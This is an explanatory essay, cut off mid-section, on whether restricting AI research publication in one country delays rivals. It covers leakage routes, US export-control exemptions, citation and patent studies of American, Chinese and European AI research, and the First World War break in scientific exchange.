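# Does Restricting AI Publication in One Country Slow Research in Others?

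## How research crosses borders and what a restriction can change

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish much of their work as conference papers and free online preprints, so a group in Beijing can read a Californian paper the day it appears, and vice versa. Governments and laboratories sometimes restrict publication, hoping that rivals who cannot build on the work will fall behind. A publication restriction is any rule or decision, by a state or a laboratory, that keeps a research result or its details out of the open literature. It may be a law, a secrecy classification, or a company's choice to announce a new model without explaining how its engineers trained it.

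Whether a restriction works depends on two quantities, delay abroad and loss at home. Delay abroad is how much longer foreign researchers take to reach a withheld result than if they had read it on publication. If a foreign group would have needed a year to make a method work with the paper, and needs fourteen months without it, the delay abroad is two months. Loss at home is the research that the restricting country forgoes or finishes later because its own researchers cannot use the withheld work either.

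### What a laboratory can publish or hold back

An AI result has several parts that can be shared separately. The smallest is the fact that something works, for instance that a model trained in a new way can solve a certain class of problems. The others are the method, which is the idea and procedure that a paper explains; the code that carries out the procedure; the training data; and the weights, which are the numerical parameters the model learned from that data. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture has the working model. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that leading American laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models instead let anyone download and run them.

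Scientific insights, code and model weights help different groups. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that a strong scientific insight is worth most to capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups more, since a capable group can rebuild it from the paper. Weights are most useful to those who cannot pay for training, which can take a great deal of computing power. So a company that publishes its method but keeps its weights private has done little to slow a well-funded foreign laboratory. If it instead releases the weights and withholds the method, everyone gets a working model but not a full account of how to make the next one.

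### The routes a withheld result can take

A result that its discoverers withhold can still reach others by at least six routes:

- Independent rediscovery, in which a second group reaches the same result without access to the first group's work. This is likeliest where many groups start from the same earlier papers and attack the same problem.
- Publication in a third country. A group elsewhere finds the result and prints it, and the restricting state has no authority over that group.
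- People who move. Employees, students and visitors take with them what they know, including tacit knowledge: know-how that people learn by practice or from one another and do not write down in papers, such as the early signs that a long training run is going wrong.
- Use of the product. A customer can study what a system does and reason back to how it works. In AI a rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.
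- Theft, whether by spies, insiders or intruders in a computer network.
- The bare news that it can be done.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes several of these routes in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the harms that true information can do. They include stolen blueprints, reverse engineering and hiring away a competitor's staff. Another is the bare news that something is possible. His example is the nuclear bomb, where a demonstration that one can be built makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may also infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. Restricting papers does not stop others from learning that a result is possible unless its existence is also kept secret, and a company that wants to sell an AI model can hardly hide that it has one.

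### How the routes add up: an illustration

The routes run at the same time, and a rival needs only one of them to succeed. A simple model with invented numbers gives a feel for the consequence. Suppose that each route delivers the result at a constant monthly rate, independently of the others. A route that takes 12 months on average has a rate of 1/12 a month. The rates add up, and the expected delay is 1 divided by their sum:

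expected delay = 1 / (rate 1 + rate 2 + rate 3 + …)

Suppose a rival would take an average of 12 months to rediscover a result, 12 months to gain a well-informed recruit, or 6 months to learn the result by studying the product. The monthly rates add up to 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/6, or 1/3, so the expected delay is 3 months, half of what the fastest route would take alone. The chance that the rival still lacks the result after a year is about 2%.

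By the same arithmetic, even completely closing a slow route adds little delay while a faster one stays open. If the restricting side could stop all study of the product, the expected delay would double from 3 months to 6. If it stopped the recruit instead, the delay would rise only to 4 months.

This model omits several things that could make the true delay longer or shorter. Routes can depend on one another. If a former employee is also the person who publishes the method in a third country, two apparent routes are really one, and the delay is longer than the model predicts. News of a success makes rivals look harder, so the rate of rediscovery probably jumps on the day of the announcement, which would shorten the delay. The rates may also change with the size of the lead. Bostrom, writing about weapons, suggested that leakage may speed up as the technological gap widens, and that a country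 may be unable to keep technology secret once it is more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's.

Some results are useful only in combination. A rival that needs three withheld results, each of which arrives after 3 months on average, must wait for the slowest, which takes 5.5 months on average. With ten such results, the average wait is nearly 9 months. Withholding several methods therefore delays a rival longer than withholding one, but the delay grows much more slowly than the number of methods withheld.

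Tacit knowledge, the know-how researchers gain through practice, is harder to account for. If foreign researchers need six months of practice with or without the paper, the restriction does not cause that delay. But if open publication would have come with working code, visits and conversations that shortened the practice, the restriction adds the time these would have saved. The delay also depends on how the research gets abroad, because a recruit brings know-how that a stolen file mostly lacks.

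### Whether others would find it anyway

The rates also differ from rival to rival, and Shevlane and Dafoe offer the most useful theory for this. They asked whether publishing an AI result helps attackers, such as people who spread disinformation, more than it helps defenders. Although they wrote about misuse rather than competition between states, their central concept, "counterfactual possession", applies to both. It means that someone would acquire the knowledge even without the publication, by discovering it, getting it from others with the same aims, or reading another group's publication. The more likely this is, the less difference it makes to withhold the result.

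Publication therefore matters most to groups in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to find it themselves. Less capable groups cannot use the paper, and more capable ones would soon have the result without it. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone extends to strong groups, since even they depend on reading about it.

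Researchers often defend publishing a risky result by arguing that somebody else will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers set this argument aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That advice needs adjusting for a national restriction. A government can impose something close to a field-wide decision within its own borders, but foreign groups remain free to publish, so it should still consider the chance of publication abroad. On this reasoning, a country with strong AI laboratories of its own is at or above the top of the Goldilocks zone for most results, and the delay should usually be short. The exceptions would be rare insights and results that take more compute to reproduce than the country has. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledged that state actors may be the hardest to affect.

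### Why most AI research is outside US export controls

An export control is a law that requires a licence to transfer listed goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. The main American rules for civilian technology with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In AI, the bureau has focused on computing power. It controls chips, and a rule now also restricts China's remote access to advanced compute. Kurland (2026) led a discussion of that rule in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. Two exemptions keep most research papers outside the regulations.

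The first exemption covers published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology and software are free of the export rules once they are available to the public without limits on further distribution. Posting them on an open website or handing them out at an open conference is enough. Authors may also send manuscripts to foreign co-authors or journal editors if they intend the work to be published. There are narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for machine-ready files for making firearms. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, open-weight models have also avoided export restrictions so far, because nobody can practically contain a model's distribution once its weights are public.

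The second exemption covers work that has not yet been published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Research counts as fundamental when scientists ordinarily publish and share such results broadly, and when the researchers have accepted no restrictions on them for proprietary or national security reasons. A company that decides to keep a result to itself loses the exemption, and the result may become subject to the rules, so the rules restrict secret results more than published ones. Even then, the company needs a licence only for certain items, destinations and recipients. These recipients include organisations on the government's Entity List and, for some kinds of knowledge, foreign nationals inside the United States.

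The definition of fundamental research closely follows a 1985 White House directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually known as NSDD-189. President Reagan issued it when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was drawing on American universities for military ends. It made it national policy that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency is to classify it, and to make that decision before awarding the grant or contract. Agencies may not otherwise restrict such research if it is unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

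That policy rested partly on evidence about how American technology reached the Soviet Union. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had studied the problem for the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It found that the transfer was significant and ran through many channels, but that universities and open scientific communication were a minor one. However, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. The directive also applies only to research that the federal government funds. A company that pays for its own AI research can publish it under the export exemptions or withhold it.

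The rules are less settled for the use of finished models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting the models off for everyone. The department lifted the last of the restrictions on 30 June (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the order had a legal basis, because a user receives answers and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The order did not restrict research papers, but it shows that a measure aimed at foreigners can also deprive domestic users of the same tools.

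### Two opposed expectations

Those who favor withholding research argue first that other countries free-ride on it. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) says that some foreign governments exploit open research environments "to circumvent the costs of research" and gain economic and military strength at American expense. On this view, even a short delay helps in a fast-moving field because it gives the leader time to make the next advance. Bostrom described a military leader who accepts that every discovery will eventually leak and stays a few steps ahead by steadily making new ones. In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, he judged the short-term effects of greater openness mostly beneficial, but warned that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives.

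The Corson panel expected the reverse. In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists (2012) quoted, it called "security by accomplishment" a better general strategy than "security through secrecy". The panel reasoned that a country leads because its researchers are productive, and that openness helps make them so. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz went further in a 1989 essay, *The Weapon of Openness*. According to *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness*, he held that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits even between adversaries, so open societies will tend to outperform secretive ones. Any one secret delays a rival only until the rival catches up, but the loss at home can compound, because colleagues who never see the result can't correct it or build on it.

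Few officials hold either view without qualification. The White House's 2026 strategy also endorses an open research environment, and the National Academies report of 1982 considered both the short-term security risks of openness and its longer-term benefits. The dispute is largely about the size and timing of the effects, and the illustration shows why the size is hard to guess. Researchers in the restricting country who work outside the secretive laboratory have much the same routes to the result as foreigners do. If their rates are the same, they too wait 3 months, and the restriction has put one laboratory ahead of everyone else, including other researchers in its own country. A government can soften this by circulating the work among cleared researchers at home, but then more people might leak it. Even an equal delay does more harm at home than abroad if researchers build on their own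 country's work more than foreigners do.

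## Who cites whom in American, Chinese and European AI research

Researchers normally cite the earlier results they use, so citations are the most common measure of knowledge flow, the use in one place of findings made in another. The more heavily Chinese AI papers cite American work, the more an American publication restriction might slow Chinese research. Chinese papers cite a mix of American and other work, and estimates of how much is American vary widely depending on what researchers count and what they compare it with.

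### National shares of AI research

China now publishes more AI papers than any other country. In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, Hung (2025) split the credit for each paper among its authors' countries. By this count, China's share of the world's AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union (excluding Britain) fell from over 57% to under 25%. The 2025 figures are provisional, and all the shares are based on the roughly 51% of papers for which the database records the authors' institutions.

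China has also caught up in frontier research, the small share of work that the next advances build on. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Chinese researchers published half as many papers as Americans in the world's most cited 5% of AI work in 2010, but in 2019 they published as many. According to Nature Index figures in Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*, American papers received 42.9% of the citations to AI work in the leading journals the index tracks in 2024, and Chinese papers received 40.2%.

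Raw counts are a poor guide to such changes. In the same index, citations of Chinese AI papers rose from 10,300 in 2015 to 144,800 in 2020. Some of that fourteenfold rise was citation inflation. The whole AI literature grew, and every new paper adds its own references, so citations would have risen even if nobody had come to rely more on Chinese work. Telling whether two countries have moved closer together or further apart requires an estimate of how many citations they would exchange based on their size alone.

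### The United States and China against a random baseline

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, made such an estimate. They took 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works, and added 1,239,696 papers from other fields that cited them. For each year they built two networks of countries, one in which the strength of the link between two countries is the number of papers their researchers wrote together, and one in which it is the number of citations between them in both directions.

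They then generated 500 random versions of each year's networks. A random version keeps, on average, each country's number of partner countries and its total number of joint papers or citations, but shuffles who is linked to whom. The comparison yields a z-score for each pair of countries:

z = (observed links − expected links) / standard deviation

The expected number of citations between two countries is the average over the 500 random networks, and the standard deviation measures how much that number varies across them. In a hypothetical case where the average is 10,000, the standard deviation is 1,000 and the real number is 8,000, the z-score is −2. The baseline matters because large countries have many links with everyone. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but papers with France made up about 5% of Italy's joint papers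 and almost 15% of Tunisia's.

Between 2000 and 2021, the numbers of AI papers written jointly by the United States and China and of citations between them both rose. Since 2008, both numbers have been the highest for any pair of countries. But the z-scores for both fell, because the numbers expected in randomised networks rose faster as the two countries' research output grew. The actual numbers therefore fell further short of the expected ones. Two other methods of randomising the networks gave the same result.

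Chinese researchers used more American work in 2021 than in 2000, though less than the growth of research in both countries would predict. A z-score measures how unusual that gap is, not how many citations are missing. If the counts grow faster than their random variation, the same percentage shortfall produces a more negative score. Gallo and colleagues also added the citations in both directions together, so their score doesn't show which country relies more on the other.

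### European countries between the two

Gallo and colleagues traced the two z-scores of each pair of countries from 2000 to 2021 and sorted the paths by shape. Two countries converge if both scores rise. Among the 30 countries with the most AI papers, Britain and Germany converged with the United States and moved away from China. Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands converged with both the United States and China. A larger group, including Australia, Brazil, Russia and Spain, converged with China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan also converged with China but moved away from the United States.

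These labels describe how a country's links are changing, so a country can converge with China and still have much stronger links with the United States. In 2017–2021 American researchers had significantly more joint papers than expected with researchers in 46 countries, while Chinese researchers did with those in only 17. The European countries do not form a bloc of their own either. The largest producers in the EU and Britain drifted apart from one another while each drew closer to smaller members.

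French, Canadian and Japanese groups increasingly work with both American and Chinese colleagues, know what each side is doing, and publish under their own governments' rules. A result withheld in the United States could therefore spread through publication in a third country, one of the routes listed in Section 1. An American restriction would leave that route open unless it also covered these groups, which would need the agreement of several governments.

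### Which side relies more on the other

AlShebli, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Beijing's central role in global artificial intelligence research*, counted citations in each direction separately and compared cities instead of countries. They assigned 2.2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2019 to the city of the last author, who usually heads the laboratory. Beijing has published the most AI papers of any city since 2002 and has received the most citations since 2007. Its researchers also cite other cities' work more than researchers in any other city do. Of their citations to the other 19 most cited cities, 55% went to American and European cities.

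Researchers in the leading Western cities cite Beijing's papers less than the city's output would predict. AlShebli and colleagues assumed as a baseline that researchers cite at random, in which case Beijing, with about 5% of the world's papers in 2017, should get about 5% of every city's references. The leading Western cities all gave it less, but so did the leading Asian cities except Wuhan and Nanjing, so Western neglect cannot be the whole explanation. The baseline treats all papers as equally worth citing, and any city that produces many minor papers will fall short of it.

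Mountain View and Redmond, where Google and Microsoft have their headquarters, were the only cities in the top 20 to get more citations than expected from all the others. If that pattern still holds, foreign researchers would be affected more if a few companies stopped publishing than by a rule restricting publication by American universities.

In an article for Brookings, the same researchers warned that the United States could harm itself by cutting off its access to AI knowledge created elsewhere. Their figures don't measure how much it would lose, because American researchers who seldom cite papers from Beijing may have little use for them or may be missing something. Publishing research openly also doesn't guarantee that researchers abroad will use it. Deep Forests, a publicly described machine-learning method from Nanjing University, gathered over 600 citations, most of them from China.

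The imbalance extends beyond AI. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 million papers published across all fields between 2000 and 2022. After allowing for distance and for how much each city publishes, they found that Chinese researchers' tendency to cite American work far exceeded American researchers' tendency to cite Chinese work, which was close to zero.

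#### Patents

Patents record inventions that are nearer to a product, and they point the same way. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to pick out AI patents among those granted in the two countries up to 2023. They then calculated how readily Chinese patents cite American ones, given how many there are to cite:

relative propensity = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

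If Chinese AI patents cited a pool of 2 million American patents 1,500 times and a pool of 4 million Chinese patents 2,000 times, the propensity would be 1.5. Any given American patent would be one and a half times as likely to attract a citation as a Chinese one, although Chinese patents got more citations in total. Fang and colleagues found that the Chinese propensity to cite American patents and the American propensity to cite Chinese patents have both risen since about 2005. Compared with other patents from the same country, Chinese AI patents cite American work more readily, and American AI patents cite Chinese work less readily. Fang and colleagues see the two countries continuing to learn from each other, with little sign of separation.

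This result doesn't necessarily contradict what Gallo and colleagues found, because the baselines differ. Gallo and colleagues compared the link between the two countries with the link expected in a random network, while Fang and colleagues compared foreign with domestic citations per patent. Fang and colleagues' index can also rise when the number of uncited Chinese patents grows. Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025) found in *Owning the Intelligence* that about 37% of Chinese AI patents remained uncited, against about 15% of American ones. The trend is therefore less well supported than the direction of the imbalance, on which the studies that count the two directions separately agree.

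Santarlasci and colleagues studied how much Europe depends on others for AI technology. They used a gravity model, which economists developed to explain why trade between two countries increases with their size and decreases with the distance between them. They applied it to citations of AI patents from 2010 to 2023. A country with 1% more AI patents exchanges about 0.7% more citations with others. Once the model accounts for the number of AI patents and for how similar two countries' technologies are, distance matters much less, and joint membership of the European Union makes no significant difference. European inventors cite the most relevant technology, which is usually American.

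The same study scored the overlap between American and Chinese AI patents, by type of technology, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 means an identical mix. This casts doubt on the idea that links between the two countries are weak simply because they work on different things.

### How much an American restriction could remove

The share of Chinese references that are to American work is a rough upper limit on what an American restriction could take away. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) traced the references in papers from 2012 to 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their percentages appear below, with others calculated from Santarlasci and colleagues' counts of patent citations among the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

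| Citing work | To US work | To Chinese work | Elsewhere or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese NeurIPS papers | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| American NeurIPS papers | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Chinese AI patents | 17% | 73% | 10% |
| American AI patents | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| EU AI patents | 59% | 5% | 36% |

If the United States had never published its AI research, Chinese conference papers would lose 34 of every 100 references. They would keep the 21 to Chinese work and, among the other 45, those to work from Europe and the rest of the world. Chinese AI patents would lose 17 of every 100 references. They would keep 73 to other Chinese patents and 10 to Japanese, South Korean and European ones.

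The 34% figure is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues removed multinational companies such as Google, Meta and Tencent, because the records seldom show which country's office did the work. They also had to discard 43% of the papers for lack of information about the authors. Excluding papers from other parts of the world and those with authors in more than one region left 1,792. Some of the 45 references in the last column probably lead to American company laboratories. If all of them did, the figure would be 79%, but that is impossible given how much Europe publishes.

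A real restriction would remove far fewer of Chinese researchers' references than the ceiling of 34 in every 100, because it would cover only some new work and other countries would publish equivalents of part of it. Suppose that the United States withheld a tenth of its papers, chosen at random, and that half of these had a published equivalent elsewhere. Chinese researchers would eventually miss 34 × 0.1 × 0.5, or fewer than 2 of every 100 references. A sensible government would try to withhold the best work instead. If that tenth would have drawn half of all citations to American papers, and half of it still had equivalents, the loss would be 8 or 9 of every 100. The figures for coverage and equivalents are invented, but the difference between the two results shows how much the loss depends on whether officials can recognise important results in advance.

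New restrictions cannot withhold papers that are already public. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) linked 6.4 million Chinese patents in all fields to earlier scientific papers that contain the same technical phrases, then looked up where each phrase had first appeared. In patents from 2025, 41% of the phrases more than ten years old came from the United States and 3% from China. Of the newer phrases, 12% came from the United States and 46% from China, compared with 21% and 7% in 2000. If these numbers are even roughly right, Chinese inventors owe a great deal to American science, but mostly to older work that is already public.

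Chen and Esposito also measured who publishes the science behind Chinese patents, regardless of where the ideas originated. The American share fell from 32% in 2000 to 17% in 2025, while China's rose from 1% to 26%. In AI, among other fields, China's share is now larger than the American share. They conclude that policies to slow China by curbing the export of scientific knowledge are becoming less effective.

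Their method has the advantage of not depending on citing habits, but a shared phrase does not prove that an inventor read a particular paper. The method also divides credit for a phrase among all the countries whose papers contain it, so a country that publishes more papers gets more credit, even if the extra papers add nothing. This is less of a problem for the figures on newer phrases, because only the first appearance counts.

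The table also shows that American conference papers take 41% of their references from American work, compared with 34% for Chinese papers. The gap is much larger in patents, where American AI patents cite one another more than five times for every time a Chinese AI patent cites an American one. European AI patents also rely on American ones far more than Chinese AI patents do. If the United States stopped publishing and didn't share the results privately, its own researchers and its allies would lose more of their usual sources than Chinese researchers would.

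In the years these records cover, a Chinese restriction could have affected at most 9% of the references in American conference papers and 3% of those in patents. Both shares are probably higher now, since China publishes a much larger share of the world's AI research than it did in 2012.

### What citation records get wrong

#### Home bias and courtesy

Researchers tend to cite work from their own country more than its share of the literature would predict. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024) reports this home bias in 71 countries, including the 49 that publish most. Researchers disagree about how strong it is in China.

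Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, studied citations to articles in 461 top journals. Chinese articles got 57.2% of their citations from China, and American articles got 37.1% of theirs from the United States. Subtracting each country's share of the world's publications leaves a home bias of 42.3 percentage points for China, the largest of any major country, and 15.9 for the United States. China's home bias was 28.5 points for articles published in 2000 and has grown since. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, found instead that China's home bias has been falling for about fifteen years. They divided the actual share of domestic citations by the share in a randomly rewired network of more than 44 million papers. China's ratio is above 1, which means some home bias remains.

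The studies disagree partly because one subtracts the expected domestic share of references from the actual share, while the other divides the actual share by the expected one. Suppose a country's expected share rises from 5% to 25% as its output grows, and its actual share rises from 30% to 60%. The difference widens from 25 points to 35, while the ratio drops from 6 to 2.4. Both calculations are correct. The ratio suits the question of whether Chinese researchers have become more inward-looking. The actual share, unadjusted for size, is more useful than either measure for judging how much of the work they draw on is Chinese.

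Home bias affects the ceiling because researchers sometimes cite papers they didn't rely on. Qiu and colleagues suspect that domestic citations are especially likely to serve other purposes, such as pleasing the referees and editors who decide whether a paper appears. In a typical 100 references from Chinese conference papers, 34 are to American work and 21 are to Chinese work. If 10 of those 21 were included only for such purposes, the American share of the remaining 90 would be 38%. Researchers also cite famous American papers for show, and excluding those citations would lower the American share. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

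#### Use without citation

Some of the most important borrowing leaves no citation. AlShebli and colleagues point out that AI applications around the world usually run on free software from American companies, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. A group may use this software every day without ever citing a paper about it. Researchers also stop citing the source of a method once the method becomes standard.

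Examiners add some patent citations, so an inventor may never have seen the cited patent. According to Chen and Esposito, Chinese patents' citations to scientific papers favour those written in Chinese and are sparse before 2010. If citations to other patents are skewed in the same way, the ceiling of 17% is too low.

#### Old data and silent laboratories

Most of these records end before ChatGPT's release and before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The cities study ends in 2019, and the networks of Gallo and colleagues and the NeurIPS sample end in 2021. The patent counts run to 2023, but patents often take years to be granted and to attract citations. Chinese dependence on American papers may since have fallen as China's output has grown, or it may have become concentrated on a few large laboratories.

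Citation records are least reliable for the laboratories most likely to withhold results. Hung notes that American AI research has partly moved into companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. A result that a company keeps to itself gets no citations, however much others would have used it. As American companies publish less, the American share of Chinese references will tend to fall, and in the records this would look the same as Chinese researchers relying less on American work.

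Studies use different conventions to assign a paper to a country. Deng and colleagues use the first author's institution, while AlShebli and colleagues use the last author's. Zhao and colleagues observe that some American laboratories consist largely of students from China, who may take their reading habits and contacts home. A researcher in Beijing who cites a Stanford paper may be citing a former supervisor, and a restriction on papers would disrupt that connection less than it would an ordinary reader's.

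### Why a citation share is not a delay

Even a perfect record of which work researchers used would not show how long they would have taken without it. A paper might have 40 references, only one of them American. If that one supplied the central idea and nobody else was close to finding it, losing it could delay the research by a year. Another paper might take half its references from American work, but losing them might delay it by only a few weeks because each had a near equivalent in a Canadian or Chinese journal. Counting references puts the first paper's exposure at 2.5% and the second's at 50%, even though the first would be delayed longer.

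The delay depends on how soon researchers would have obtained the result through the other routes in section 1, and citations don't measure that. They may even be misleading, because researchers cite most heavily in crowded areas, where independent rediscovery is most likely. A heavily cited result can therefore be one that others were about to find.

In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) estimated how long Chinese research topics lagged behind American ones. They compared the keywords of AI papers written entirely in China with those of papers written entirely in the United States between 2000 and 2019. The lag had disappeared by 2018, which fits the idea that China's laboratories were by then strong enough to find many results themselves. But working on the same topics is easier than getting the same results, and throughout those years Chinese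 researchers could read American papers as soon as they appeared. The lag might have been longer without that access. Estimating how much longer requires looking at periods when access stopped, as it did after 1914 for scientists on opposite sides of the First World War.

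## Researchers cut off from foreign work: the First World War and China's loss of Google

Before 1914, scientists in Europe and America read one another's journals, met at international congresses and shared a catalogue that listed nearly every scientific paper in the world. The First World War ended most of this exchange, and a boycott by the winning side delayed its return until the mid-1920s. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this break to measure how losing foreign research affects scientists. It provides the strongest evidence that the loss itself slows science, because the cut was sudden, was unrelated to the state of any field, and hit some fields much harder than others.

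### The war and the boycott, 1914 to 1926

The war split the scientific world into the Allies, led by Britain, France and later the United States; the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary; and neutral countries such as Switzerland, the Netherlands and Sweden. Many scientists took sides enthusiastically. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals publicly defended their army's conduct in Belgium, and the British chemist William Ramsay called in *Nature* for postwar "restrictions of the Teutons". Leading chemists on both sides worked on poison gas.

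Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue with its arrival date, which let Iaria and colleagues measure the delays. A German chemistry journal, the *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie*, took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. It still took close to 150 days in 1919 and about 100 in the early 1920s. The French *Comptes Rendus* took 21 days before the war and 57 at worst. General disruption at German publishers explains only a small part of the German delays, since the physics journal *Annalen der Physik* reached the University of Heidelberg with far less delay than it reached Harvard.

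International scientific meetings almost stopped during the war. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Just before the war ended, Allied scientists declared that they would not resume personal relations with their enemies until the Central Powers could be "readmitted into the concert of civilized nations". They then founded the International Research Council, whose statutes excluded those countries. Organisers kept German scientists out of every international conference in 1919, about 85% of conferences in 1920, and about half in 1924 and 1925. Germany had 174 delegates at the 1908 mathematicians' congress, none at the 1920 and 1924 congresses, and 106 at the 1928 congress.

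*International Knowledge Flows* (Iaria and Waldinger, 2015), an earlier version of the research, reports that the neutral countries joined the new council to avoid isolation and lobbied for the Germans' return. The Allied majority outvoted them in 1922 but ended the boycott in June 1926.

### Did the two sides stop reading each other?

Iaria and colleagues first checked whether less knowledge passed between the warring camps. They took 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930 and sorted their references to work from the preceding five years by whether that work came from the author's own country, another country in the same camp, or the enemy camp. After 1914 the enemy share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85% from its pre-war level.

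The 0.22 is the change in the gap between the home and enemy shares, which widens both when scientists cite the enemy less and when they cite their compatriots more, so it doesn't mean that 85% of the references to enemy work disappeared. Because the three shares add up to about 1, the published estimates imply that the share of references to recent enemy work fell by about half, from roughly 26% to 14%, while the home share rose from about 60% to 70%.

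Spite does not seem to explain why researchers cited fewer new enemy papers. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy, they should also have dropped older enemy papers, which they had been able to read before the war. Iaria and colleagues found no such fall after 1914 in citations to research published between 1903 and 1913. The results also barely changed when they left out chemists, who aroused the most resentment because of poison gas.

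The test is good but not perfect, since a bitter scientist might still cite an old standard method while ignoring a living rival's latest result. Iaria and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on references. They scored the similarity of paper titles with latent semantic analysis, which recognises related words from the contexts they share. After 1914, papers became 0.47 standard deviations less similar to recent enemy papers, relative to papers from home. Refusing to cite enemy scientists out of spite would not by itself have changed what people worked on. Papers from neutral countries showed neither change.

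It is less clear how fully the exchange recovered. In the 2015 version, citations between the camps returned to their pre-war pattern after 1926, although some Allied work from the early boycott years never reached the Central Powers. In the 2018 version, which uses a different measure, the gap was still 0.19 wider after the boycott than before the war.

### Comparing fields by whose work they had used

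Iaria and colleagues tested whether scientists who read less foreign work do just as well by reading more research from their own country. They used a comparison-group study, which compares changes among people affected by a restriction with changes among similar people who were not.

The researchers began with 8,734 scientists who already held university posts by 1914, so that people entering or leaving the profession could not distort the result. For each field in each country, they used pre-war references to measure how much it had relied on frontier research from home, from allied countries and from the future enemy. They defined frontier research as the 1% of papers most cited by the time of the study, a century later. They then compared how each scientist's yearly output in 160 leading journals changed after 1914.

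American biochemists and biologists show how this works. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and American biochemists directed 32% of their references to frontier work to the enemy camp. For American biologists the figure was 6%. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

effect = (change in biochemists' output) − (change in biologists' output)

If biochemists fell from 0.45 papers a year to 0.25, and biologists from 0.40 to 0.35, the effect would be −0.20 − (−0.05), or −0.15 papers a year. Any harm the war did equally to both groups, such as the loss of students to the army, cancels out. The full analysis makes this comparison across all fields and countries at once.

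These output levels are invented, but −0.15 is close to the real estimate. American biochemists published about 30% less after 1914, relative to American biologists. Italian physicists, who had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, published 55% less than they would have if their field had used only frontier research from Italy.

The quality of the work suffered too. In fields as exposed as American biochemistry, the estimated fall in a scientist's chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination equalled the entire pre-war chance, though this estimate is rough because the sample has only 234 nominees. Scientists in exposed fields also introduced fewer new terms, and fewer of those terms later appeared in American patents. The term "magnetron", for example, was used by an American physicist in a 1923 title and later appeared in patents for radar and microwave ovens.

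#### The best research mattered most

For the same share of references, scientists who had relied on the enemy's top 1% of papers lost more than twice as much output as those who had relied on its top 3%, and over four times as much as those who had relied on its top 5%. A little under half of the references to the top 3% were to papers in the top 1%, so the main estimates are close to what one would expect if losing access to the top 1% caused nearly all the decline in output and losing access to the next 2% caused almost none.

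The exact ratio is uncertain. When Iaria and colleagues compared scientists only with others in the same field and camp, such as American biologists with British ones, the loss for the top 1% was still larger than the loss for the top 3%, by a factor of about one and a half.

In absolute terms, scientists who had published more than the median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest, but the less productive half lost a larger share of their prewar output.

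#### Whether the war itself was to blame

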